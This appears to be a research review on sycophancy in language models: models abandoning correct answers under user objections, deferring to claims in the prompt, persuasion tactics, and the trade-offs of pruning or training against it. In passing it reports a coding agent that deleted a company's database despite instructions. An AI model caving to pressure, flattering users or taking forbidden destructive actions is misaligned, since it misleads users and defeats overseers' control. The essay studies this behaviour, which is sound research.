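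Other evidence fit this explanation less well. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with opinions that users put in the prompt, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. When the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models a year later, the models showed little or no sycophancy. Later researchers attributed sycophancy to pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training, depending on which models and prompts they used.

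Three studies from October 2026 help explain the disagreement. In earlier tests, the person who objected usually also named another answer and was the user the model was serving. The new studies vary these three factors separately.

### How firmly the model held its answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families, all with seven or eight billion weights. Each family included a base model and at least one assistant built from it, and two families also included versions from the training stages in between. The researchers gave each model a multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with an added line such as "I think the answer is B". Both times they measured the probability of each option letter at the start of the model's answer.

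These probabilities give exact values for the two numbers in the Canberra example, the gap and the push. The gap is log p(a) − log p(x), where a is the model's own answer and x the rival. If s is the extra line that names x, then

push = gap − [log p(a | s) − log p(x | s)].

A flip to the rival requires a push at least as large as the gap.

Suppose that a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the rival 0.20. The gap is log(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. The user's claim changes the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.45, so the lead is now log(0.40/0.45), or −0.12. The push is therefore 1.22, which exceeds the gap, and the answer flips. An answer with a probability of 0.95, against 0.02 for the rival, has a gap of 3.86. The same push leaves it with a lead of 2.64, which means that it is still about 14 times as likely as the rival. (A large push does not guarantee a switch to the rival, because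 with four options a third answer may come out on top.)

This picture held well when the claim arrived together with the question. Yao and colleagues took the questions each model got right and sorted them into fifths by the size of the gap. The push varied by at most a factor of two or three between the fifth with the smallest gaps and the fifth with the largest, while the gap grew several-fold, so the flip rate dropped steeply. A model's overall flip rate in this test therefore depends mostly on how large its gaps are.

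Post-training increased the lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of two to twenty, though accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets. The assistants flipped less often than their base models, even though the claims pushed them at least as hard. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because a large lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions.

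### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues wrote 40 kinds of statement that named an answer option, to test how much of the pressure on a model comes from the person making the claim. One of them, "One of the listed options is B", mentioned the option without endorsing it. Others attributed the answer to the user, a professor, an unsigned note, or a stranger who is almost always wrong about such things.

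Merely mentioning option B made models more likely to choose it. The mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest statement, in which the user insisted. The adversarial-ML framing predicted this kind of effect from a stray "Sydney" in the context. No claim made a model less likely to choose the option it named, no matter who made the claim. People have a reason to avoid an answer from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, but the models still moved towards it.

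The speaker mattered too. In base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion shifted the log-odds by about one unit more than a mention did, while the unreliable stranger's statement shifted them about as much as a mention. Yao and colleagues then compared the effects of ten pairs of statements on each base model and its released descendant. Across all families and question sets, the same statement in the pair had the stronger effect on both models in 196 of 200 cases.

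The base models therefore ranked speakers much as the assistants did, even though no rater had rewarded them for agreeing. They presumably learned the ranking from text in which professors are right more often than strangers. This supports the prediction that a speaker's status matters, but not the explanation that the model is trying to please the speaker.

Post-training mostly widened the gaps in the ranking, by amounts that varied between model families. In the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants, the professor and the user scored two to four units above a mention. The models that developers built on Llama 3.1 had roughly the same gaps as their base model.

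Yao and colleagues also ran part of the test on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The push was no weaker in larger models, but they gave relatively more weight to the professor than to the user. Larger assistants also discounted the unreliable stranger more. The discount was only 0.2 units in the smallest Qwen2.5 assistant and between 3.6 and 4.3 in the three larger ones. Some assistants therefore show something like the vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe in people, at least towards a source that the prompt openly labels as unreliable.

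### Capitulation to an objection

The results differed when the user spoke after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues first used the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which names no option and so cannot make any particular letter more likely by mentioning it.

Base models largely kept their correct answers. When answers were ranked by how firmly the model held them, the three base models that the researchers could measure dropped at most 20 per cent in nearly every fifth of the ranking, and close to none of the firmest. Most of the released assistants dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest ones. The base models received the exchange in the same chat format as the assistants, so the format alone does not explain the difference.

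Yao and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins, deference to a claim in the prompt, which comes from pretraining, and capitulation to an objection, which comes from post-training. This distinction resolves much of the earlier disagreement, because Perez and colleagues had measured deference to opinions in the prompt, while researchers who attributed sycophancy to post-training had often measured capitulation in conversation.

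Human psychology correctly predicted that criticism would have an effect even without a suggested answer, and that assistants would switch more than base models. The usual explanation based on human approval fits less well, because models already gave in after instruction tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only instruction tuning gave in most often, and preference training then lowered the rate. In the OLMo-2 family, the rate rose at every stage. Yao and colleagues cannot say which part of post-training is responsible. One possibility, which they did not test, is that users in the training conversations object mostly when the assistant is wrong, so the model learns to treat an objection as a sign of a mistake.

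An objection that named an alternative had a much larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the assistants switched to X on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right. They chose X on 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence accompanied the question. In most model families, the assistants also no longer kept their firmer answers more reliably. Every post-trained version of OLMo-2 dropped all its firmest answers, and the Mistral and Llama 3.1 assistants dropped nearly all of theirs.

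A simple margin model does not predict this, because if an objection had a roughly constant push, an answer with a gap of 3.86 would survive an objection that overturns one with a gap of 1.10. By definition, an answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the gap, so the push in these conversations must have been large enough to cancel even the largest gaps. Yao and colleagues call this pattern compliance with the user's disagreement, because evidence of fixed strength should change an answer with a small gap more easily than one with a large gap.

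The Qwen2.5 assistant was an exception. It switched on nearly all of its loosest answers but on only about a quarter of its firmest, where it switched less often than its own base model did. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model comply indiscriminately. Not all base models kept their answers when the user named an alternative. The Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half of its answers, whatever the gap.

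### Objections without answers, and answers without objections

A typical challenge combines what the user does (objects, agrees or asks again) with an answer that the user supplies. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two by giving the same model the same questions and changing only the second message. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. The table shows how many answers changed after each kind of message.

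| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure | 5 | 0 |
| Asks again, with "Again, briefly" | 12 | 4 |
| Agrees with the answer | 8 | 2 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 71 | 12 |
| States the correct answer without objecting | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer without objecting | 77 | 1 |
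| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

Tran concludes that the model responds to the answer string rather than the speech act. This is true of corrections. Stating the correct answer repaired 57 errors, and adding an objection repaired only eight more. Objecting alone repaired 12. The pattern held across 27 everyday paraphrases, where messages that named the correct answer corrected errors on about 28 per cent of all questions, compared with about 3 per cent for messages without an answer. In nearly all the other combinations of models and question sets, supplying the correct answer also repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

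Tran's conclusion is too strong when applied to the loss of right answers. The model dropped 71 right answers after an objection that contained no answer, almost as many as after a plainly stated wrong answer. It dropped 12 in the baseline condition, a short request to answer again, so the objection accounts for about 50 percentage points of the loss. The supplied string determines which answer the model switches to, but an objection alone is enough to make it abandon the right one. Tran describes the objection's effect as added randomness because the new answers scattered without any direction, but a person might respond the same way to the unspecific criticism in Gudjonsson's test.

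Human psychology does not easily explain the last two rows. If social pressure made a suggestion more persuasive, a wrong answer with an objection should overturn the most answers, but it overturned 30, while the wrong answer alone overturned 77. Tran used five templates for the objections, and something in their wording may have made the model more cautious. The adversarial-ML framing would lead us to expect this kind of sensitivity to wording, although it did not predict the direction of the effect.

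Added text can lead a model to drop a correct answer even when nobody disputes it. Tran took questions on which four models had kept their first answers when asked again, and gave each model one sentence from a document about the question. When the sentence contained the correct answer, the models corrected 67 to 76 per cent of their errors. When it did not, they corrected 2 to 12 per cent, and accuracy on the questions they had first answered correctly fell from 100 per cent to between 30 and 78 per cent, depending on the model. A sentence supplied after an answer may imply that the answer needs another look, but it does not express disapproval.

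Tran also examined whether the model's confidence changes along with its answer. This bears on whether "credulity" is the right word, since credulity concerns belief. If a user talks someone out of a belief, different signs of that person's confidence should move together. In Qwen2.5-7B they did not. When the user merely asked again, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the probability of the words in its answer rose. Stated confidence fell just as much when the user agreed. This weakens Huang and colleagues' suggestion that falling confidence could serve as a warning sign, at least for this model.

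Tran's most informative measure is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. By this measure, the model adopted an answer it rated as probably false, which looks more like giving in to the user than believing them. The other models Tran tested did not show exactly this pattern, but their signals also conflicted.

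### The user as source and as audience

A user both makes a claim and reads the reply, and a flatterer cares about the user as a reader. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the two roles separately in tests of four recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. To make the claim plausible, they used the wrong option that another model had rated most likely.

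The models followed false claims from every type of source. They changed their answers far more often for an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than for the user, but more often for the user than for a friend or another person with no credentials. In a separate test, Shapira and colleagues gave a source a stated accuracy of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, and the models followed it more often as that figure rose. The researchers also wrote prompts in which the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user.

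This differs from what Yao and colleagues saw in small models, where the user's insistence had more effect than the professor's. Their larger models shifted towards the professor, which may explain the difference.

To test whether it matters that the user will see the reply, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models might have ignored the instruction, so the researchers checked that the models could report who would receive the reply. To check that the models could also act on this information when it mattered, the researchers added a choice between two options, one of which earned points only if the user saw the answer.

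Someone who agrees to win approval should agree less when the other person cannot hear, so the result is evidence against deliberate flattery. But training on human approval could still have given the models a habit of agreeing that operates no matter who reads the reply. The models were also told in both conditions that only factual correctness counted, which might have reduced any tendency to flatter.

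Shapira and colleagues propose that sycophancy about facts is a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers given new information. On their account, the model gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight, which is closer to human credulity than to eagerness to please. Models also respond systematically to stated accuracy. This goes beyond what the adversarial-ML framing predicts, because the prompts differ only in a number and the models respond to what that number means.

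Another experiment counts against a special tendency to agree with the user. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a passage of evidence after a wrong answer. They presented the same content either as a reference note or as something the user thought. On average across the question sets, all four models corrected fewer errors with the user's version. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 54 per cent of its errors with the user's version and 61 per cent with the note.

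### Models that did not know the answer

Some flips have little to do with deference or approval because the model had no good answer to begin with. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models questions in six languages, then challenged their answers without naming an alternative. They sorted the results by whether the first answer was right and whether the model kept it.

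On questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 65 per cent of trials. It dropped a right answer in 23 per cent of trials, and in about 41 per cent it changed an answer that was already wrong, which Pokharel and Agrawal call uninformed deference. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 52 per cent of trials, and more than half of those changes were from right answers. The two failures would look similar in a benchmark that reported only the total, although Llama mostly needs better knowledge and Qwen needs more resistance as well.

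When models changed a wrong answer, they switched to the right one between 40 and 45 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, a random choice among the other three would be right a third of the time. An objection to a wrong answer therefore seems largely to prompt the model to guess again, and counting all such changes as sycophancy overstates the harm.

The differences between languages are awkward for a simple account based on distribution shift, which predicts more failures where training data are thinner. On the misconception questions, Qwen2.5-7B was most accurate in English, at 70 per cent, yet it dropped 64 per cent of its right answers there. In Japanese its accuracy was 60 per cent and it dropped only 10 per cent. If capitulation comes from post-training, a model with more post-training in English might well capitulate most in English, but Pokharel and Agrawal did not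 test this. GPT-5.4 mini, the most accurate of the three, dropped between 16 and 26 per cent in every language. (With 100 questions per language, small differences between these figures mean little.)

Human psychology was no better at predicting which kinds of pressure would work. An emotional appeal worked best on Llama, while a flat statement that the answer was wrong worked best on GPT-5.4 mini. For Qwen, what worked best depended on the questions. Pokharel and Agrawal also reworded the exchange so that the model was assessing a third party instead of replying to the user. If a model drops right answers because it is giving in to a person, removing that person from the conversation should make it drop fewer. The share of right answers that Qwen dropped fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, but Llama's share rose by 2 to 14 points.

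### The cost of reducing sycophancy

If deference to users is part of a general process of updating, making a model less sycophantic may also make it harder to correct. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27 per cent of suggestions from a credible source, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so some of the suggestions Opus 5 rejected would have corrected its errors.

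Part of this contrast could arise because some models are surer of their answers and so resist every claim. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with and without instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. With the instructions, models deferred less to credible sources as well as to the user.

They then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models. The loss on a response, ℓ = −log p(response | prompt), is higher when the response is less likely. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately −w · ∂ℓ/∂w. The researchers averaged this quantity over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. Removing a weight with a high average should make giving in less likely. Of the several billion weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of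 the others to zero.

On new questions, the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B changed under user pressure fell from 57 to 38 per cent. When the user pushed back after the answer, the share fell from 85 to 49 per cent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no such effect, and scores on general tests stayed close to the original.

The examples used to choose which weights to prune contained no credible sources, yet the pruned model also responded less to credible sources. When Llama had got a question wrong and a credible source supplied the right answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.1 before pruning and by 2.9 afterwards. The effect of a user's false claim fell less, from 5.6 to 3.6, so in Llama pruning reduced useful updating more than the fault it was meant to remove. Pruning worked better in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect of the useful correction fell from 24.9 to 18.7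 and the effect of the user's false claim fell from 16.4 to 9.4.

Shapira and colleagues also selected weights using only examples with credible sources. Between 30 and 39 per cent of these weights were among the 1,000 they had selected for sycophancy. The overlap was 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, and about 1 per cent when they selected for plain factual recall. Sycophancy and the response to credible sources thus appear to share some but not all of their mechanism, so a more selective remedy may be possible.

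These findings don't extend to flattery in general. The pruned models were about as likely as before to praise a user's poem or argument and to endorse a user's account of a personal conflict. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that these behaviours share a mechanism with deferring to users about facts.

Training against sycophancy, like pruning, can make a model less likely to accept valid corrections, as Tan and colleagues' results with Llama suggested. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep right answers under unsupported pressure, to accept corrections that came with evidence, or to do both. On fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure lowered its rate of giving in by 33 points and its rate of accepting evidence by about 50 points. Training for both goals still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

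Training a model to resist does not always make it less likely to accept evidence, however. On questions about little-known people and things, the same Llama model gave in 42 points less often after this training and accepted evidence about 10 points more often.

Warning a model, as one might warn a gullible person, can make it give in less often, but can also lower its accuracy. Shapira and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct. The rate at which it gave in fell from 58 to 4 per cent when the user merely wished for a certain answer, but only from 90 to 79 per cent when the user offered a reason, even an empty one such as having eliminated the alternatives. The same warning cut the model's score on a test of academic knowledge from 57 to 36 per cent.

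Giving a model room to reason looks more promising. In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiments, asking models to think step by step lowered the rate at which they dropped right answers by 13 to 33 points in every combination of model and question set, whereas telling Llama to put accuracy above agreement had almost no effect. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving in and self-correction behave like one tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has enough room to reason, they behave as separate tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Much of the evidence for a trade-off comes from models that had to reply with a letter or a short phrase, so it may overstate the problem for models that reason first.

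Whether an objection does harm overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive changes, from right to wrong, from progressive ones, from wrong to right. Suppose that a model answers a share a of questions correctly, drops a share c of its right answers after an objection and corrects a share r of its wrong ones. The objection raises accuracy only if

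(1 − a)r > ac.

For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, r must be more than nine times c. The more accurate a model is, the more selective it has to be about changing its answers.

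## Is gullibility one trait that carries over from test to test?

Calling a person gullible predicts that they will be fooled in new situations. The phishing study by George and colleagues confirmed one such prediction. For language models, the word is useful only if the models that are fooled on one test also tend to be fooled on others. Otherwise, a developer who has measured one kind of failure has learned little about the next.

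Even in people, measures of gullibility only modestly predict who will be persuaded. In three experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion and faced fluent arguments against their own answers. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher were persuaded about 4 percentage points more often. Most of this difference came from one of the ten subscales, which measures how willing people are to think hard. Expertise in the subject gave no clear protection.

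*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats sycophancy in language models as one part of a wider vulnerability to how a task is presented. It proposes testing for the wider vulnerability, including the effects of authority, the order of evidence and emotional tone.

### Two kinds of pushback

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct check. It tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 controlled replays of short conversations. In most of them, the model had read a first-person account of some act and judged it morally wrong or acceptable. The user then added one line and asked for a final answer. A matched control was identical except that it left out that line. The effect of a line is the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it.

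One narrator, for example, had poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 preliminary runs and kept its verdict when the user only asked for a final answer. When the user began by saying they were fairly confident the act was wrong, the model switched to "wrong".

Three of the lines stated the opposite opinion, with the user sounding hesitant, fairly confident or certain. Three politely disputed the answer without offering another, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a flat statement that it was wrong. Two were insults, and one supported the model's answer.

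Huang and Zhang used rank correlation to check whether the same models were gullible on each test. Rank correlation compares the order of the models on two tests and ignores the sizes of the effects. The table gives a worked example with four of their models.

| Model | Effect of a fairly confident opinion (points) | Rank | Effect of a mild dispute (points) | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
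| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 1 | 4.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 3 | 21.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 4 | 15.2 | 2 | 2 |

With n models and a difference in rank d for each, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1).

Here the squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. A value of 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order, −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that knowing one order does not help to predict the other. (These four models are striking cases, so their correlation is lower than that of the whole group.)

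The three opinions ranked the ten models similarly, with an average agreement of 0.82, and so did the three polite disputes, with an average of 0.88. The average agreement between an opinion's ranking and a dispute's ranking was −0.01. Huang and Zhang found the same separation when they repeated the test with 80 new accounts and a paraphrase of every line. A model's response to a user's opinion was therefore almost no help in predicting its response to a bare objection, much as Yield and Shift can vary separately in people. The opinions differ from the disputes both in naming a verdict and in how they express confidence, so the experiment does not show which difference matters.

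Users who sounded more certain were not reliably more persuasive, contrary to what human suggestibility would lead us to predict. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted more as the user's confidence rose, by 19, 26 and 31 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted less, by 36 points when the user's opinion was hesitant, then by 14 and 11 as confidence rose.

Resistance seems to carry over from test to test more than yielding does, at least among the most resistant models. Claude Opus 5 did not measurably shift under opinions or disputes, even on accounts where its own judgement was divided. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, changed its first answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays. One could reasonably call both models firm across these tests, but no equally broad label fits the models that gave way.

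### Uncertainty, answer format and subject

A model's overall score also depends on how many questions it was unsure about. Huang and Zhang measured this with the 21 preliminary runs, counting an account as near the model's decision boundary if at least four runs went against the majority. The effect of a fairly confident opinion was about 40 points larger on these accounts than on accounts where all 21 runs agreed, and the effect of a mild dispute was about 37 points larger. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 92 points on its ten near-boundary accounts, compared with 25.5 overall.

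This matches the earlier point that a small gap makes a switch more likely. It also makes it harder to rank models by suggestibility, because different models were unsure about different accounts. One model might rank as more suggestible than another only because the test happened to include more accounts that were difficult for it.

Certainty did not fully protect models from being swayed by opinions. Claude Sonnet 5 still shifted by 17.5 points on accounts where its runs had been unanimous. Such accounts were so common that they produced about half of the total effect for the three models that opinions moved most.

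The figures so far come from free replies that ended with a verdict. When the models had to answer yes or no, the agreement between the opinion and dispute rankings rose from about zero to 0.65, but some of that rise could come from a bias towards the word "no" under pressure. A consistent respondent who is asked whether an act was wrong and whether it was acceptable should say yes to exactly one question, and under pressure the models said no to both too often. When Huang and Zhang counted only the phrasing in which a changed verdict required a "yes", the agreement was 0.34. A benchmark that uses yes-or-no questions could therefore make gullibility look like a more general trait than it is, because the models share a bias towards one word.

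The models' ranking by gullibility changed again when the subject changed. Six of them also did an arithmetic task, following two counters through many steps of a small program and saying whether one counter ended above or below a threshold. A fairly confident opinion shifted Claude Haiku 4.5 by 68 to 75 points on this task, but by only 13 on the moral accounts. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely moved on the arithmetic. On questions near their decision boundaries, the effect on these two was 61 and 65 points smaller for arithmetic than for moral questions.

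Because arithmetic has right answers, the researchers could also check whether models switched to right or wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated in response to pushback. The share of its replies that showed numerical working rose from 15 per cent in the control to between 70 and 91 per cent under four of the six opinions and disputes, and between 85 and 94 per cent of those replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often switched without showing any work, and when given a fairly confident opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. "Gullible" might describe Haiku's behaviour on this task, but it describes Sonnet's poorly, even though a simple flip rate counts both.

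### Equal averages in a simulated emergency department

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about tactics in a medical study, *SycoEval-EM*. They had 19 models play a doctor whose patient wanted something that clinical guidelines advised against. The patient, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. It used one of five tactics over ten exchanges: fear, stories about other patients and doctors, persistent demands, treating the request as already settled, or citing supposed research.

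The five tactics worked about equally often, in 35.1 to 39.3 per cent of encounters. Peng and colleagues inferred that "models vulnerable to one form of pressure are generally vulnerable to all forms".

Equal averages do not support that inference, because models may fall for different tactics and the differences may cancel out. This happened when Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged correct trivia answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. The two models switched to a wrong answer almost equally often overall, in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases.

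| Challenge | Qwen | Llama | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple doubt ("Are you sure?") | 49.7% | 37.8% | 44% |
| Emotional appeal | 37.7% | 52.4% | 45% |

Doubt worked significantly better than emotion on Qwen and significantly worse on Llama, although the two challenges look equally strong when results are pooled across the models. The models also failed in different ways. Llama withdrew its answer without settling on another in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.4 per cent for Qwen.

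Testing the inference in the medical study requires each tactic's success rate on each model. Peng and colleagues report averages by tactic and totals by model, and the totals determine those rates only at the extremes. The tactics worked on Mistral Medium 3.1 in all 75 encounters. They never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok-3 Mini, and they worked once on each of three other models. They worked 66 times on each of two others. Even if all nine failures on one of those two models involved the same tactic, that tactic still worked in 6 of its 15 encounters.

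We can't tell from a mid-range total whether a model gives in equally often under every tactic. GPT-5 mini gave in 35 times, which could mean seven times under each of the five tactics, or every time under two, five times under a third and never under the other two.

The researchers' statistical analysis attributes 64 per cent of the remaining variation to differences between models, which is good evidence that some models were much more compliant than others in this setting. But it cannot detect a model that is weak against one tactic in particular, because it gives each model a single overall level of compliance and assumes that a tactic has the same effect on all of them.

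Whichever tactic was used, the patient also returned to the request after a refusal and kept escalating for ten exchanges, so insistence alone may account for much of the success. The study was also too small to have a good chance of detecting differences of less than about 15 points between tactics.

Peng and colleagues report results by model for the three medical requests, which were for opioids, antibiotics and a scan. GPT-5 never prescribed the opioids or the antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52 per cent of encounters. A hospital that had tested it only on drug requests would have concluded that it never gave in. Most models gave in less often on opioids than on scans, but GPT-5 mini gave in most often on opioids, at 56 per cent, and least often on antibiotics, at 32 per cent.

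### Persuasion profiles

Other experiments also find that models differ in which tactics work on them. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) found that Cialdini's seven principles ranked differently in effectiveness across six open models. Authority was the strongest principle for two models and the weakest for another. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), every tactic made a GPT model and a Mistral model more likely to change their stance and keep the new one through eight unrelated exchanges. A Llama model did this most often when the researchers used no tactic. Without this comparison, researchers could easily mistake the Llama model's changes of stance for susceptibility to persuasion.

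Profiles may carry over somewhat within a model family. In the multilingual tests by Pokharel and Agrawal, emotional pressure was the most effective kind against Llama-3.1-8B, as it was against the much smaller Llama in Aamir and Bin Adil's study. Two models are too few to establish this, but similar training could produce such a resemblance. Simply repeating the challenge was the least effective kind of pressure against all three models in the multilingual tests.

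The misinformation tests by Huang and colleagues provide evidence of a broader weakness. On most questions where a model could be misled, more than one of their persuasion strategies worked. This overlap within a model could occur without a general trait of gullibility, because many kinds of persuasion should be able to change an answer that the model only slightly favors over the alternatives.

### Why some studies find large differences between models

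*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of the task, the model and the tactic in one design. It asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off. The user then pushed a particular answer for three turns, either by plain repetition or with one of twelve additions, such as a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal.

They fitted a statistical model to the results and removed each of the three influences in turn. The full model scored 0.523 on McFadden's R², a standard measure of fit. Removing the kind of task lowered the score by 0.485, while removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139 and removing the tactic lowered it by 0.009. Repetition alone worked in 15.0 per cent of conversations, and the fallacies and emotional appeals worked slightly less often.

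All eight models almost always stuck to established facts, giving in 1.3 per cent of the time overall. In conversations about personal choices, which had no correct answer to abandon, they endorsed the user's preference 77.0 per cent of the time, and this was every model's highest rate.

Logic puzzles gave a cleaner comparison because Yang and colleagues could ask two questions about the same puzzle. The models adopted the user's answer 6.4 per cent of the time when a single clue was enough to refute it, and 29.7 per cent of the time when refuting it took at least four. Most of these concessions came from models that could not solve the problem anyway. On the harder questions, models that usually got the problem wrong without pressure gave in 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for models that usually got it right.

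These results seem to conflict with the medical study, in which differences between models dominated, probably because the studies used different kinds of tasks. All three medical scenarios involved a patient asking for unnecessary treatment, whereas Yang and colleagues' tasks ranged from school facts to unsolvable questions and life decisions. If a study uses only similar tests, each model's behaviour will look like a stable trait. The share of variation that a study attributes to the model therefore depends partly on how varied its questions were.

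An audit of Google's models shows both a general difference between models and large differences between tasks. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts in seven categories. Gemini models scored the replies from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance, with 5 the worst. Across all 8,830 replies, pairwise correlations between these scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.40.

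Keough interprets this as evidence that failures cluster. But the correlations are moderate, and some of the agreement may arise because one judge produced all three scores. The correlations are also across replies rather than models, so we cannot infer from them whether a model that is sycophantic in one category is sycophantic in another.

The category scores are more informative. Without any instruction against agreeing, the models' average sycophancy score was 1.72 when users asked for help with something unethical and 3.27 when they demanded praise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15 on praise, the highest of the eight models. It also scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Flash in all seven categories except authority pressure. This is some evidence that it is more sycophantic than those two models in general.

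Gullibility in people is supposed to be lasting, but here a short instruction from the developer to put truth above agreement reduced the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, and the average for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. The same weights produced both sets of scores, so any such trait would have to belong to a model together with its instructions.

### Asking models to describe themselves

Psychologists often measure traits by asking people about themselves, and researchers can do the same with chatbots. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as obedient and rebellious. They compared these ratings with how traits tend to occur together in people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.87 for the models from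 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. None of the Llama, Qwen or OLMo models exceeded 0.49, and some described themselves in contradictory ways, such as Llama 4, which rated itself both kind and traitorous.

A model that describes itself coherently has learned which traits belong together in a character, but it might not behave like that character. Prama and colleagues compare these self-ratings with reported failures, including a legal brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT and a coding agent running on Claude that deleted a company's database after being told not to take destructive actions. These incidents show that a model can rate itself as knowledgeable or careful and still fail badly.

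They don't show whether the models that rate themselves as more careful fail less often. Nobody measured the failure rates of the 22 models, and one of the incidents involved Google's Bard, which was not one of the 22.

Ratings by outsiders avoid the problem of self-description. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people across three studies read conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots. The rating items formed three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three, so "sycophancy" does describe something people recognise. But the correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, so a chatbot could agree with everything and still flatter very little. Each participant rated only one conversation, so the results concern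 how the three groups go together in readers' impressions, not how a model behaves from one test to the next.

### How narrow a trait word has to be

Some descriptions of a model do carry over. In Huang and Zhang's data, the rankings of models under a user's opinion agreed at 0.93 with those from an earlier wording of the opinions, and at 0.78 to 0.93 between answer formats. The description "easily moved by a user's opinion on moral questions" is therefore useful for predicting which models will give way under a different wording or answer format. It is no longer useful without "on moral questions", as the arithmetic results show, or if "pushback" replaces "opinion".

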